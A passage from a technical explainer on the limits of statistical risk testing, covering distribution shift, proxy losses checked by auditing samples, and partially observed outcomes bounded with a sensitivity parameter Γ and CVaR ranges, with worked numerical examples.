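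This approach also saves runs, since only the 40 rules in those 20 pairs need fresh tests. The tests must be fresh because plug-in selection tends to pick rules whose original results were lucky. The average over all 200 choices is still the right figure for judging whether the whole procedure is worthwhile.

### Errors that no sampling bound covers

All these checks assume that the tests measure the right loss under the right conditions. If they don't, more runs only tighten the bound on the wrong number, as with the cost models in the tumour simulation that stayed biased regardless of the number of patients.

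A release rule that passes its test can exceed the risk limit when conditions change. Suppose a rule fails in 0.2% of ordinary storms and 10% of extreme ones. If 2% of storms are extreme, its overall failure rate is about 0.4%, and with enough runs it passes a 1% limit. If extreme storms later make up 10% of the total, the rate rises to about 1.2%. More runs with the old mix of storms would not reveal this. An operator who tests the two kinds of storm separately can recalculate the risk for any mix, and a rule that passes for each kind passes for every mix of the two. Separate tests don't help with a kind of storm that nobody has simulated.

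**A proxy for the loss.** The tests may record something easier to measure than the real loss, such as the water level at a gauge instead of damage to houses, or an automatic judge's score instead of harm to a user. The operator can limit this error by checking a random sample of runs in full, because

$$P(\text{real failure})\le P(\text{proxy failure})+P(\text{real failure that the proxy misses}).$$

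Suppose the operator has a 97.5% upper bound of 0.6% on the first term and checks 1,000 runs in full without finding a missed failure. The 97.5% upper bound on the second term is then 0.37%. The real failure rate is at most 0.97% with 95% confidence, which just meets a 1% limit. Without the full checks, the operator would have no basis for a claim about real failures.

**Unobserved outcomes.** Past decisions can determine which outcomes are known. A bank sees repayments only for the loans it granted, and a hospital may not learn what happened to patients who went elsewhere. The preprint *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that such records can be compatible with opposite conclusions. Suppose outcomes are known for a quarter of a population, and half of those are 0 and half are 1. One predictor always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and a wrong prediction has a loss of 1. Both are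 wrong on half of the known cases. If all the hidden outcomes are 0, the first predictor has a CVaR of 0.25 over the worst half of cases and the second has a CVaR of 1. If all the hidden outcomes are 1, the two values are reversed.

To say anything about the whole population, the analyst has to assume a limit on how different the hidden cases are. Mansouri uses a number Γ. For cases with the same known features, the odds of the outcome among hidden cases must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds among observed ones. If the failure rate among observed cases is p, the rate among hidden ones then lies between

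$$\frac{p}{p+\Gamma(1-p)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\Gamma p}{1-p+\Gamma p}.$$

Suppose inspectors recorded the damage in 60% of seasons and found severe floods in 0.8% of those. With Γ = 3, the rate in the other seasons could be from 0.27% to 2.36%, so the overall rate is between 0.59% and 1.42%. If the limit is 1%, we can't tell from the records whether the rule is safe, even if they cover thousands of seasons.

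Mansouri derives the corresponding range for CVaR, and also derives bounds that allow for sampling error. In a simulation with Γ = 2 and a tail fraction of 25%, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases reduced the average interval width from 0.61 to 0.15. The part of the width due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.095.

Recovering some of the hidden outcomes can reduce that part. Mansouri gives priority to cases where the two possible outcomes would lead to very different losses in the tail, where their probabilities are most uncertain, and where finding out costs little. In a test on real loans with known repayments, Mansouri hid about 55% of the outcomes and then recovered about 16% of the hidden ones. Choosing which ones to recover by this rule removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity, compared with 16% when choosing them at random. The calculation holds the predictor and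 the loss level that defines the tail fixed.

Setting Γ = 1 assumes that hidden cases resemble observed ones. In the same test, the method with this setting ranked every pair of predictors at two tail fractions and got 16 of the 120 comparisons wrong. With the correct value of 3 and a tail fraction of 5%, it ranked 37 of 60 pairs correctly and left the other 23 undecided.

The analyst can't estimate Γ from the data and has to justify it from outside knowledge. Even with the correct Γ, the estimated ranges contained the true CVaR in only 11 to 14 of 20 repetitions for each predictor and tail fraction until Mansouri widened them for sampling error. With any tested Γ below 2, the unwidened ranges never contained the true CVaR.
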